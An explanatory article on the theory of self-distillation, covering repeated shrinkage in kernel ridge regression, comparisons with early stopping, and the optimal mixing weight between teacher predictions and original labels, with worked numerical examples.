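# Why a self-distilled model can beat its teacher: the theoretical explanations

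## What self-distillation is and what needs explaining

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it for compression, because a small student can learn to match much of a large teacher's accuracy while needing less computation to run. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher (the same layers and the same number of adjustable weights) and, in the standard version, trains on the same inputs. Even so, the student often makes fewer mistakes than the teacher on new data.

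Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, reported the effect in image classifiers and language models. One student model cut the error on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in a hundred classes, from 18.25% to 16.95%. They were also among the first to call the method "self-distillation". Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, used their formulation in the first mathematical theory of the effect, and warned that others use the term for a range of related ideas.

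### One round, step by step

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Its training set gives each photograph a hard label, which is a single class. The model outputs one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 become 94.7% cat, 4.7% dog and 0.6% truck. A list of probabilities like this is a soft label.

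Dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax makes the label softer still. At T = 4 the same three scores give 57%, 27% and 16%. The order of the classes stays the same, but the small probabilities affect training much more.

The student's loss, the quantity that training pushes down, has two parts. Cross-entropy, CE(y, s), compares the student's probabilities s with the hard label y; it is minus the logarithm of the probability that s assigns to the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(t ‖ s), measures how far s lies from the teacher's probabilities t, and it is zero when the two agree. A mixing weight ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the balance:

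loss = (1 − ξ) · CE(y, s) + ξ · T² · KL(t(T) ‖ s(T))

where t(T) and s(T) are the two sets of probabilities at temperature T. The T² looks odd, but it only does bookkeeping: as *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) notes, it makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperature. The gradient of the second term contains a factor 1/T, and the gap between the two softened distributions shrinks by roughly another 1/T. Without the correction, raising the temperature would quietly turn the teacher down.

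The student trains only on the original labels when ξ = 0 and only on the teacher's predictions when ξ = 1, which is pure distillation. For values in between, at T = 1, the loss equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy against a blend of the original label and the teacher's prediction. With ξ = 0.5, the photograph above would get the label 97.3% cat, 2.4% dog, 0.3% truck.

One round then runs as follows.

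1. Start a network from random weights and train it on the hard labels. This is round 0, and the result is the teacher.
2. Run the finished teacher over every training photograph and store its scores.
3. Start a second network of the same design from new random weights, and train it on the same photographs with the mixed loss.
4. Compare the two networks on photographs that appeared in neither training run.

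For a further round, the student becomes the teacher and the procedure goes back to step 2.

### Overfitting, bias, variance and the ridge penalty

Most of the proposed explanations depend on the idea that the teacher has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted the random noise in its training data along with the trend. For example, a polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through ten points scattered around a straight line, but between those points it will swing far from the line. It therefore predicts new points poorly despite having zero training error.

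The error on new data has two sources, bias and variance. Suppose a quantity has the true value 2, and the only data is one measurement y, whose noise has variance 4. Using y as the estimate is right on average (no bias) but has variance 4, so the expected squared error is 4. Using y/2 instead gives an estimate that averages 1. Its bias of −1 adds 1 to the expected squared error, and its variance is a quarter as large, which adds another 1. The total is 2, so in this example the biased estimate has half the expected squared error of the unbiased one.

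A ridge penalty produces this kind of shrinkage. It fits a number b to the measurement y by minimizing (y − b)² + λb², where λ is the ridge penalty, which gives b = y/(1 + λ). Setting λ = 1 gives the halving above, and no other value does better in this example. The estimate is under-regularized if λ is smaller, with too much variance, and over-regularized if λ is larger, with too much bias. In a regression with many weights, λ multiplies the sum of their squares. Weight decay, which pulls a neural network's weights towards zero during training, is closely related.

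### The puzzle

The soft labels in step 2 come from the teacher, which depends only on the training photographs, their hard labels and some random numbers unrelated to the task. The student's labels therefore add no information about the task beyond what was already in the training set, which is why Mobahi and colleagues called the gain a mystery. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, connect the puzzle with the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no computation on a data set can increase the information it carries about an unknown quantity. It seems, then, that a student can at best equal its teacher.

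But the theorem limits only what the best possible use of the data could yield. A second training run can still improve on the first, because the first may not have used the data well. In the one-number example, a teacher with λ = 0.25, which is too small, gives the estimate 0.8y, with an expected squared error of 2.72. If the student treats that estimate as the measurement and fits again with the same λ, its estimate is 0.64y and its expected squared error is 2.16. The student improves on the teacher without any new measurements because the teacher shrank its estimate too little and the second fit shrinks it further.

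Self-distillation can also increase the error. By the same arithmetic, a teacher with the ideal λ = 1 has an error of 2, while its student, which predicts 0.25y, has an error of 2.5.

In this example, a single fit with λ = 1 would have beaten the successful student. Self-distillation in neural networks may also be just an indirect way to correct a badly tuned teacher. If so, tuning the teacher properly should eliminate the gain.

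### How large the gain is

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, had this suspicion about the early results. The teachers in the theoretical papers were weak. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, for example, Mobahi and colleagues had reported 80.5% accuracy for a ResNet50 teacher and 81.3% for its student. Pham and colleagues took a smaller network, ResNet18, and tuned it until the teacher alone reached 95.57%. One round of self-distillation, with ξ = 0.5, raised that to 95.84%.

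That is 27 more correct answers on a test set of 10,000 photographs. Each figure averages three runs, and the spread between runs was 0.15 points for the teacher and 0.10 for the student, so this result alone is only suggestive. The paper's results with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the photographs) are firmer. On CIFAR-10, the teacher reached 97.15% and the student 97.40%, with much less spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 78.22% to 80.71%, which removes about a ninth of the teacher's errors. A caveat for all of these numbers is that, at least in the experiments over several rounds, Pham and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored best on the test set, which inflates the absolute accuracies and could distort small gaps.

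These benchmarks are old and the networks are small by today's standards. The best recent measurement comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained language models of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text, going over the text many times. They measured the loss on held-out text, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. They tuned the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay to get the best single model they could, which had a weight decay sixteen times the usual value and a loss of 3.57. A student of the same size, trained on a mixture of the real text and text sampled from that model, reached 3.44. Runs that differ only in their random seed vary by about 0.008, so chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 0.13.

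Kim and colleagues also report a larger drop, from 3.71 to 3.44, but that teacher was deliberately more overfitted, with settings that suit members of an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are averaged), so the gap of 0.13 is the fairer figure. That gap also counts against the deflating reading, at least in its simplest form, because an extensive search over the usual settings, including weight decay, did not match the result of one round of self-distillation.

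There is less evidence outside images and text. *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) studies networks that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. It reports a force error of 0.092 eV/Å for the teacher and 0.083 for a student of the same design, while the energy error barely changed (0.38 to 0.37 eV). The student beat the teacher only when the weights on the parts of its loss changed during training. The teacher's loss weights were fixed, so the schedule may explain some of the improvement.

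### One name, several procedures

Papers on self-distillation differ in what exactly they do, and a theorem about one procedure need not hold for another.

The most important choice is which labels the student trains on. Mobahi and colleagues analyse pure distillation, whereas Pham and colleagues keep the original labels in the loss. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, also keep the original labels, but allow ξ, the weight on the teacher, to be any real number, including values above one or below zero.

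The inputs can also differ. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026), by the same three authors, considers the case where the original training set is gone and the student trains on fresh inputs labeled by the teacher. A gain is less puzzling here because the fresh inputs, though they come without correct answers, carry information about what inputs look like. Kim and colleagues depart further from the standard version, since their teacher generates the whole text, including both inputs and labels.

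The explanations also differ in whether the student's starting weights matter. Furlanello and colleagues drew new random weights for every student. Had they copied the teacher's weights and used pure distillation, the student would have matched the teacher's labels from the first step, and the distillation loss would not have changed its weights. In ridge regression, every starting point leads to the problem's single solution, so the starting weights don't affect the result. A theory built on ridge regression therefore gives random initialization no role, while the theory that students learn features their teachers missed depends on it.

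Finally, papers differ in whether they study one round or many, and in whether the penalty changes between rounds. Dang and colleagues, in their paper on the original inputs, use the same λ for teacher and student. Mobahi and colleagues instead fix how closely each round must fit its labels and set the penalty to achieve that fit.

### What an explanation has to fit

An explanation has to show how a single round of self-distillation can produce a gain, even from a well-tuned teacher. It should also predict that later rounds add little or nothing, as Pham and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. An account in which every round contributes something new explains the initial gain but wrongly predicts further gains from later rounds.

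An explanation also has to allow for cases where the student does worse than its teacher. Furlanello and colleagues found that error on CIFAR-10 rose for their two largest networks, from 3.77% to 3.86% and from 3.37% to 3.54%. These changes are small, and they don't report the spread between runs. Dang and colleagues point out that in ridge regression, a purely distilled student of an over-regularized teacher can do worse than the teacher. When Kim and colleagues left out the real text and trained the student on the teacher's samples alone, the loss rose from 3.71 to 4.07.

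The image experiments of Furlanello and colleagues rule out pure distillation as the cause. Their CIFAR-100 student had an error of 16.95% when trained on the teacher's predictions alone and 17.68% with the original labels mixed back in. Their language models, by contrast, improved only with the original labels included. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the image teachers generally got every training example right, while the language teachers were far from fitting their training data that closely.

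## Repeated shrinkage in kernel regression

In the one-number example, a single fit with a larger penalty would have beaten self-distillation. This changes when there is more than one number to estimate, because a ridge penalty shrinks some parts of a solution much more than others, and refitting a model to its own predictions widens the difference. Mobahi and colleagues worked out how this happens in a broad family of regression methods.

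### Fitting to a tolerance

Take a training set of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, where each label is a number. Many functions pass close to all of these points, so a learner needs some way to choose between them. Mobahi and colleagues take the simplest function that fits well enough:

minimize R(f) subject to (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ ε

Here R(f) is a regularizer, which measures how complicated the function f is. One example is the integral of the squared second derivative of f, which is large for a wiggly curve. The tolerance ε is the largest average squared error allowed on the training labels. The problem fixes a tolerance rather than a penalty because people who train large networks can usually push the training loss down to any level they choose, but it is unclear which penalty would produce that level.

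If the average squared label is already ε or less, the function that is zero everywhere fits well enough, and no function is simpler. Mobahi and colleagues call this outcome collapse. In every other case the best function uses up the whole tolerance, because any slack would leave room for a simpler one. It is then also the function that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λR(f)

for some penalty λ above zero. This is kernel ridge regression, the version of ridge regression that fits curves and other nonlinear functions. Choosing ε therefore amounts to choosing λ, although the λ that results depends on the labels and has no simple formula.

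### One factor for each eigendirection

Each regularizer comes with a kernel g(x, x′), a function that measures how strongly a label at x′ pulls on the fitted value at x. Let G be the n × n matrix with entries g(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n, and let gₓ be the list of values g(x, xᵢ)/n for a new input x. The solution is

f(x) = gₓᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ y

where I is the identity matrix and y the list of labels.

The formula is much easier to read in the right coordinates. The matrix G has n eigendirections at right angles to each other. Each one is a pattern of values across the training inputs, and any set of labels is a sum of these patterns in different amounts. If the labels contain an amount zₖ of the pattern with eigenvalue dₖ, the fitted values contain the amount

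dₖ/(dₖ + λ) · zₖ

So a fit multiplies each pattern by its own factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 when the pattern's eigenvalue is much larger than λ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. If R penalizes wiggles, the patterns with large eigenvalues are smooth and those with small eigenvalues oscillate quickly. The penalty then removes mostly fast oscillation, which helps as long as that oscillation is mostly noise.

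### Shrinkage over several rounds

A purely distilled student has the same inputs and kernel as its teacher, so the eigendirections are the same too, and fitting the teacher's values multiplies every pattern by a factor once more. After t rounds, the fitted values contain the original amount zₖ times the product

[dₖ/(dₖ + λ₀)] × [dₖ/(dₖ + λ₁)] × … × [dₖ/(dₖ + λₜ)]

and nothing else about the solution changes from round to round. The penalties have subscripts because Mobahi and colleagues hold ε constant while the labels get smaller. The average squared error of a fit is (1/n) Σₖ (zₖλ/(dₖ + λ))², so when the amounts zₖ shrink, λ has to grow for the error to reach ε again. Each round therefore shrinks harder than the one before.

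It helps to look first at the simpler version in which λ never changes, which Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, analysed. Take a strong direction with eigenvalue dₛ and a weak one with eigenvalue d_w. After t fits, counting the teacher's as the first, the strong direction's factor exceeds the weak direction's by exactly

[(1 + λ/d_w)/(1 + λ/dₛ)]ᵗ

The number in brackets is greater than 1, so the ratio grows geometrically. Theorem 5 of Mobahi and colleagues is the counterpart for a constant tolerance. Write ‖y‖ for the length of the label vector (the square root of the sum of the squared labels) and r for ‖y‖/√(nε). Then after t fits the ratio is at least

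[(r − 1 + d_min/d_w)/(r − 1 + d_min/dₛ)]ᵗ

where d_min is the smallest eigenvalue. In both versions every direction shrinks, and the weak ones shrink faster. Mobahi and colleagues describe this as sparsification, because the solution comes to depend on fewer and fewer patterns, but they mean it in a relative sense. Before collapse, none of the factors is exactly zero.

The number of rounds is finite when each fit stops at an average squared error of exactly ε. The predictions then lie √(nε) from the labels, so each round moves them by that distance, and their length falls every time. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the length falls by exactly √(nε) per round, and the solution collapses to zero after about r rounds. If they are unequal, the predictions do not move straight toward zero, and Mobahi and colleagues prove that there are at least (r − 1)/κ rounds before collapse, where κ is the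 largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Theorem 5 holds for the same number of fits. Borup and Andersen show that with a constant penalty, pure distillation reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

A smaller tolerance ε allows more rounds before collapse, with less shrinkage in each. Mobahi and colleagues prove that it also increases the total sparsification their bound guarantees. At ε = 0, however, distillation has no effect, because the teacher reproduces its labels exactly and the student trains on those same labels. A classifier can put every training photograph in the right class without reproducing the labels exactly, since its probabilities still differ a little from the hard labels. For two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, the bound in the limit of small ε is e^0.09, which guarantees only that the strong direction's factor will end up at least about 9%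 larger than the weak one's. The actual difference can be many times that, as the next example shows.

### When the extra shrinkage helps

Suppose there are two eigendirections, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and both teacher and student use λ = 0.1. The teacher's factors are 1/1.1 = 0.909 and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The student's are the squares of these, 0.826 and 0.25.

Now suppose the labels contain noise with variance 0.1 in each direction. If the true amount of a pattern is θ and the fit multiplies the noisy amount by b, the expected squared error in that direction is the squared bias plus the variance, (1 − b)²θ² + 0.1b².

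If the signal has size 1 in the strong direction and 0 in the weak one, the teacher's error is 0.008 + 0.083 in the strong direction and 0.025 in the weak one, or 0.116 in total. The student's error is 0.030 + 0.068 in the strong direction and 0.006 in the weak one, or 0.105 in total. The student is worse than the teacher in the strong direction (0.098 against 0.091), but it has a lower total error because it removes most of the noise the teacher leaves in the weak direction, where there is no signal.

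If the same signal lies in the weak direction instead, the teacher's error is 0.358 and the student's is 0.637, because the student loses three quarters of the signal.

| Fit | Strong factor | Weak factor | Error, signal in strong direction | Error, signal in weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, λ = 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.116 | 0.358 |
| Student, one round | 0.826 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.637 |
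| Student, two rounds | 0.751 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.824 |
| Single fit, λ = 0.175 | 0.851 | 0.364 | 0.108 | 0.491 |

The last row has the best single penalty for a signal in the strong direction. Its error of 0.108 is still above the student's 0.105, so here self-distillation does something that tuning the teacher's penalty can't. The margin is only about 3%, and a second round more than wipes it out. For a signal in the weak direction, the best single penalty is about 0.011, with an error of 0.189. The same teacher is therefore under-regularized for one signal and badly over-regularized for the other, while the student's factors are identical in both cases. Whether the student improves depends on where the signal lies. (These are errors in recovering the true values at the training inputs. At new inputs, the two directions may count for more or less.)

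The general result behind this comes from *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026), which studies linear regression in the limit where the number of input features grows in proportion to the number of examples. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, a well-tuned ridge fit has the lowest error of any method that scales each eigendirection by a factor that depends on its eigenvalue, so self-distillation can't improve on it. The eigenvalues of the training data still differ, but only by chance, so directions with large eigenvalues are no more likely than those with small ones to contain the signal.

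### Larger penalties and early stopping

In this setting, raising the penalty is equivalent to loosening the tolerance, and neither reproduces the student. A single fit needs λ = 0.3 to bring the weak factor in the example down to 0.25. This also lowers the strong factor to 0.769, compared with 0.826 for the student, and gives an error of 0.119 when the signal is in the strong direction.

In a single fit, the strong factor is always less than 10 times the weak one, because 10 is the ratio of their eigenvalues here. It approaches that limit only when λ is so large that both factors are almost zero. Repeated fits at λ = 0.1 give ratios of 1.8, 3.3, 6.0 and 10.9, so the fourth exceeds what any single fit can achieve, whatever its penalty. This is the core of the argument by Mobahi and colleagues that self-distillation is not a form of early stopping.

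But they use "early stopping" to mean a larger ε. The term usually means halting gradient descent after fewer steps, which produces different factors, and they say their analysis does not address it. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) lists the formulas for several such methods. For gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the factor after training time s is 1 − e^(−ds). If training stops at s = 2.88, the weak factor in the example is 0.25, the same as the student's, but the strong factor is 0.944. With the signal in the strong direction, the error is then 0.098. Stopping at the best time, about s = 2.25, lowers it to 0.095. One round of self-distillation with its best penalty reaches 0.103.

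So the argument shows that self-distillation differs from a looser tolerance, but it gives no reason to prefer it to stopping training early, which works better in this small example.

The same list includes iterated ridge regression, which resembles self-distillation but has nearly the opposite effect. It fits each new model to the residuals, the part of the labels that earlier fits missed, and adds the result to those fits. After two fits at λ = 0.1, the factors are 0.992 and 0.75, which is less shrinkage than the teacher's. Refitting strengthens the regularization only when the new labels are the model's own predictions.

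Mobahi and colleagues also tested early stopping on neural networks. They ran repeated rounds of self-distillation with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and recorded each model's loss on the original training labels. They then trained new networks from scratch on those labels, stopping each at one of the recorded losses. If self-distillation only amounted to fitting the labels less closely, the two sets of networks should have had similar test accuracy, but their accuracy differed with both squared error and cross-entropy.

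In these runs, however, the distilled networks' training loss on the original labels fell from round to round at first and only later rose, which doesn't fit the theory. Mobahi and colleagues take this as further evidence that self-distillation differs from early stopping. The two do differ, but in kernel regression this loss can only rise, because every round moves every factor further from 1. Something else must have lowered it in the first few rounds. Perhaps the early networks had not finished training, which would let a later network fit the original labels better. Borup and Andersen suggest that additional training has a similar effect for students that keep some weight on the original labels.

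### The equivalent kernel

Mobahi and colleagues connect the shrinkage to generalization by way of a second kernel. They show that the model after t rounds is the same function as a single ridge fit to the original labels, with the teacher's penalty λ₀ but a different kernel. The new kernel has the same eigendirections as the old one, with eigenvalues

d†ₖ = λ₀ / [(dₖ + λ₀)(dₖ + λ₁)⋯(dₖ + λₜ)/dₖᵗ⁺¹ − 1]

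In the two-direction example, one round replaces the eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 with 0.476 and 0.033. The student's factors are then 0.476/(0.476 + 0.1) = 0.826 and 0.033/(0.033 + 0.1) = 0.25.

The student is equivalent to an ordinary ridge fit, so existing theorems about ridge fits apply to it. One of them uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels. For these kernels it is proportional to the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues, which falls from 1.05 to 0.71 in the example. Lower complexity gives a smaller bound on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on new data. A more refined bound depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall off, so it also improves when the weak directions shrink faster.

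However, this bounds only the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself. A model that has collapsed to zero has no gap but is useless. Each round tightens the bound but worsens the fit to the training labels, so the sum of the two can rise or fall. In the example, the complexity falls by the same amount whether the signal lies in the strong direction, where the error falls, or in the weak direction, where it nearly doubles.

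### A curve and some image classifiers

To illustrate the theory, Mobahi and colleagues fit a curve to eleven evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The labels are sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the regularizer is the integral of the squared second derivative, and the tolerance is 0.04 (0.045 in their published code). Without regularization, the curve overfits badly. With it, self-distillation first brings the curve closer to the true sine wave, then flattens it too much. After three rounds, the solution collapses. The small coefficients of the eigendirections shrink faster than the large ones, as Theorem 5 predicts.

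This example favours self-distillation because the signal lies in a direction that the penalty shrinks only slightly, as in the first case of the two-direction example. With this regularizer and these evenly spaced points, the eigendirections are sine waves, and their eigenvalues fall roughly with the fourth power of the frequency. The true function is the sine wave with the second-largest eigenvalue, while the noise is spread over all frequencies. If the true function had oscillated rapidly, self-distillation would have made the fit worse from the first round on.

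The curve also shows that the guarantee on the number of rounds is loose. The fitted function must be zero at both ends of the interval, where two of the training points lie. The matrix G therefore has a zero eigenvalue, so κ is infinite and the guaranteed number of rounds is zero, although three rounds were possible.

Borup and Andersen repeated the exercise with a different kernel and a constant penalty of 0.2. Pure distillation again improved the fit at first, but then the fitted curve shrank towards zero.

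Mobahi and colleagues trained a neural network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using squared error between the softmax probabilities and the labels. They ran each chain of self-distillation for more than ten rounds and repeated it ten times from new random weights. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds. Test accuracy rose at first, by the modest amounts already quoted for CIFAR-10, and then declined steadily. Chains trained with cross-entropy behaved similarly, as did VGG-16, an older image network, on CIFAR-100. As far as Mobahi and colleagues know, nobody had observed the decline before, because earlier experiments had stopped after one or two rounds.

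Repeated shrinkage correctly predicts the overall pattern, in which accuracy rises and then falls. This is not very specific evidence for the theory, because accuracy would also eventually decline if students copied some of their teachers' mistakes and added their own. The experiments also used a small, constant weight decay and a limited number of training steps, whereas the theory assumes each round fits its labels to the same tolerance.

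Another of their results is harder to explain by shrinkage. They replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely class, so that the student trained only on hard labels, and self-distillation still improved test accuracy. A teacher that fits its training data closely changes only a small fraction of the labels this way. Rounding removes almost all of the gradual shrinkage that the kernel theory relies on. Mobahi and colleagues call the improvement surprising and suggest a link with learning from noisy labels.

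### What the theory leaves out

The algebra above depends on squared error, for which the fitted values are a fixed matrix times the labels. Cross-entropy has no such formula. Each round's factors would depend on the predictions themselves, and a product of factors no longer describes the result. Mobahi and colleagues found similar curves with cross-entropy but leave its analysis to future work, so the theory doesn't yet explain those curves.

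The theory also assumes that the kernel stays the same. The case for applying it to neural networks is that extremely wide networks, trained in small steps on squared error, behave like kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. These networks hardly change their internal features during training. Networks of ordinary width do, which is a large part of why they work so well on images and text. A student that starts from new random weights may learn different features from its teacher, which would give it a different kernel with different eigendirections. The theorems don't cover this case, and experiments are needed to test whether real networks show the predicted shrinkage.

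Even within kernel regression, none of these results guarantees that the error on new data will fall. Theorem 5 describes the relative size of the factors, and it also holds in the example where self-distillation nearly doubles the error. Pure distillation cannot undo excessive shrinkage, because each further factor is below 1. The papers that prove improvements over ridge regression, including *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) and work by Dang and colleagues and by Lecoiu and colleagues, mix the original labels back in and tune the mixing weight.

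## Mixing the teacher's predictions with the original labels

Pure distillation can only shrink a solution further, so it can't correct an over-regularized teacher. If the student's loss keeps some weight on the original labels, the mixing weight ξ controls how much extra shrinkage the student gets, and a negative ξ reverses that shrinkage. Dang and colleagues use an exact formula for the effect of ξ in ridge regression to work out when one round of distillation helps and by how much.

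### A weighted average of two models

With squared error, the student minimizes

(1 − ξ) · (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ξ · (1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f)

where ŷᵢ is the teacher's prediction for input i. Expanding the squares shows that this has the same solution as an ordinary ridge fit to the blended labels (1 − ξ)yᵢ + ξŷᵢ. The two weights always add up to 1, so the terms in f(xᵢ)² stay the same whatever ξ is, and the problem has a single solution even if one of the weights is negative.

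A ridge fit is also linear in its labels, which means that fitting a weighted sum of two sets of labels gives the same weighted sum of the two separate fits. The fit to the original labels is the teacher, and the fit to the teacher's predictions is the purely distilled model. Therefore

student = (1 − ξ) · teacher + ξ · purely distilled model

Once these two models exist, the student for any ξ takes no further training.

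### A step along the derivative

The purely distilled model has a second description. In an eigendirection with eigenvalue d, the teacher's factor is d/(d + λ). Its derivative with respect to λ is −d/(d + λ)². Multiplying the derivative by λ and adding the result to the teacher's factor gives

d/(d + λ) − λd/(d + λ)² = d²/(d + λ)²

which is the purely distilled model's factor. Every prediction is a sum over eigendirections, so the same relation holds for whole functions, at new inputs as well as training inputs:

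purely distilled model = teacher + λ · (derivative of the teacher with respect to λ)

Putting this into the weighted average gives

student = teacher + ξλ · (derivative of the teacher with respect to λ)

As λ grows, the teacher's predictions move along a curve, and the derivative is the curve's direction at the current λ. The student takes a straight step in this direction if ξ is positive and in the opposite direction if ξ is negative. For small ξ, this is nearly the same as refitting the teacher with the penalty (1 + ξ)λ.

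For larger ξ, mixing is no longer close to a change in λ. In the two-direction example, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and λ = 0.1, pure distillation (ξ = 1) gives the weak direction a factor of 0.25, while doubling the penalty gives it 0.333. In *Optimal Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, a talk on these results, Rinaldo (2026) warns that changing the teacher's λ does not in general produce the student.

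Dang and colleagues show that the derivative identity also holds for kernel ridge regression and for ridge penalties that weight some coefficients more than others.

### The best mixing weight

Let E(λ) be the teacher's average squared error on test data and E′(λ) its slope, which is the rate at which the error changes as λ increases. Let D(λ) be the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and the purely distilled model's, also on test data. The student's predictions differ from the teacher's by ξ times the gap between those two models, so its error is a quadratic in ξ:

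student's error = E(λ) + ξ · λE′(λ) + ξ² · D(λ)

The slope appears in the middle term because the gap is λ times the derivative of the teacher. The quadratic is lowest at

ξ* = −λE′(λ) / (2D(λ))

where the student's error is E(λ) − λ²E′(λ)² / (4D(λ)).

By the strict-improvement theorem of Dang and colleagues, the student with the best ξ has a lower error than the teacher if the slope isn't zero and the two models don't make identical predictions on the test data. Because λ and D are positive, the formula also gives their sign rule, which is that ξ* must have the opposite sign to the slope. An under-regularized teacher, whose error would fall with a larger penalty, needs a positive ξ, and an over-regularized one needs a negative ξ. The rule depends on the slope at the teacher's own λ. As Rinaldo notes, the error curve can have several low points, so a teacher whose λ is below the overall best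 value can still need a negative ξ.

The theorem assumes only that certain averages are finite. It holds for any particular training set, whether or not the true relationship is linear, and even if the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

Setting ξ = 0 returns the teacher, so the best choice of ξ can never do worse than the teacher. The nontrivial part of the theorem is that ξ = 0 is the best choice only where the error curve is flat.

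The quadratic also implies that the student beats the teacher for any ξ between 0 and 2ξ* and does worse outside that range. Pure distillation (ξ = 1) therefore helps only if ξ* is greater than ½. This makes its mixed record less surprising, since a teacher that is only slightly under-regularized can be too close to its best penalty for pure distillation to help.

### Weights above one and below zero

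Most work on distillation keeps ξ between 0 and 1, so that the student's labels lie between the original ones and the teacher's predictions. Dang and colleagues find that the best ξ is often outside this range.

If ξ is above 1, the original labels get a negative weight. The student then trains on the teacher's predictions minus (ξ − 1) times the residuals y − ŷ, which pushes it away from the part of the labels the teacher did not fit. This is called "anti-learning", and it helps when the teacher's penalty is far too small. Das and Sanghavi had already argued for setting ξ above 1 when the labels are very noisy.

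If ξ is negative, the student's labels are the original labels plus |ξ| times the teacher's residuals. This exaggerates what the teacher missed and makes up for too much shrinkage. Dang and colleagues call it "pro-learning". At ξ = −1, the student is exactly the same as two fits of iterated ridge regression.

The two-direction example, with noise of variance 0.1 in each direction, shows all three cases.

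| Signal in | Teacher's λ | Teacher's error | Best ξ | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 0.01 | 0.181 | 10.6 | 0.092 |
| Strong direction | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.91 | 0.105 |
| Weak direction | 0.1 | 0.358 | −1.51 | 0.199 |

In the first row, keeping ξ at or below 1 would leave the error at 0.165. In the last row, pure distillation raises the error to 0.637, while a negative ξ removes almost half of the teacher's error.

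The student in the first row also beats the best single ridge fit, which had an error of 0.108. The teacher in that row is much worse than the tuned one, but its penalty is so small that a large step removes nearly all of the weak direction (its factor falls to 0.03) and leaves the strong direction's factor at 0.89. A single ridge fit can't produce both factors, whatever its penalty. In the last row, the student's error stays above the best single fit's 0.189.

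### Estimating ξ from data

The best value of ξ, written ξ*, depends on the slope of the test error, which nobody knows exactly. The guarantee that the student never does worse than the teacher therefore holds only when ξ is chosen using the true test error. A practical method has to estimate ξ*, and if the estimate has the wrong sign or is more than twice the size of ξ*, the student will be worse than the teacher.

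The usual approach is to train a student for each of several values of ξ and compare them on held-out data. The quadratic makes this unnecessary. Let rᵢ be the teacher's error on example i, with its sign, and pᵢ the purely distilled model's. Then the best ξ for those examples is

Σᵢ rᵢ(rᵢ − pᵢ) / Σᵢ (rᵢ − pᵢ)²

Borup and Andersen derived an equivalent formula for errors on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training). The one-shot method of Dang and colleagues uses the training data instead. Residuals on the training data are too small because each model has already been fitted to those labels, so the method first enlarges them by dividing each model's residuals by 1 − df/n. Here df, the effective degrees of freedom, is the sum of that model's shrinkage factors. This correction, called generalized cross-validation, is larger for models that shrink less, because their df is larger.

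Dang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true ξ* as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Computing it requires only the teacher and one purely distilled model, without held-out data. But the training data must resemble the test data, because a shift between them doesn't show up in the training residuals.

They tried the method on two regression datasets from the public UCI repository and on CIFAR images, for which they fitted ridge regression to the features of a pretrained network. In their plots, the student with the best ξ never has a higher error than the teacher, and ξ* changes sign where the teacher's error is lowest. These plots only illustrate the theorem, because they computed that ξ* from the test labels. The one-shot estimate of the student's error is more useful, because it uses only training data and still follows the test error closely,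 especially on the CIFAR data. Choosing ξ with this estimate also gives negative weights for over-regularized teachers.

The best ξ is harder to estimate when only fresh inputs labelled by the teacher are available. Dang and colleagues prove that unlabelled inputs alone can't determine it, but a small labelled set can. The derivative identity no longer holds either, because the teacher and student have different inputs. Dang and colleagues also show that a student trained on the original inputs does at least as well as one trained on an equal number of fresh inputs, provided that both use their best ξ, the input features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the true coefficients have no preferred direction. Rinaldo adds that more unlabelled data can increase the error.

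For neural networks, Borup and Andersen used their formula as an approximation. They trained chains of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with fixed weights between 0 and 0.9 on the original labels, and another chain with the weight estimated in each round. The estimated weights gave about the same accuracy as the best fixed weight, and required two training runs per round instead of one for every candidate weight. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because a network isn't linear in its labels. The result suggests that the quadratic is a reasonable guide to choosing ξ for neural networks, although the experiment covers only one network and one dataset.

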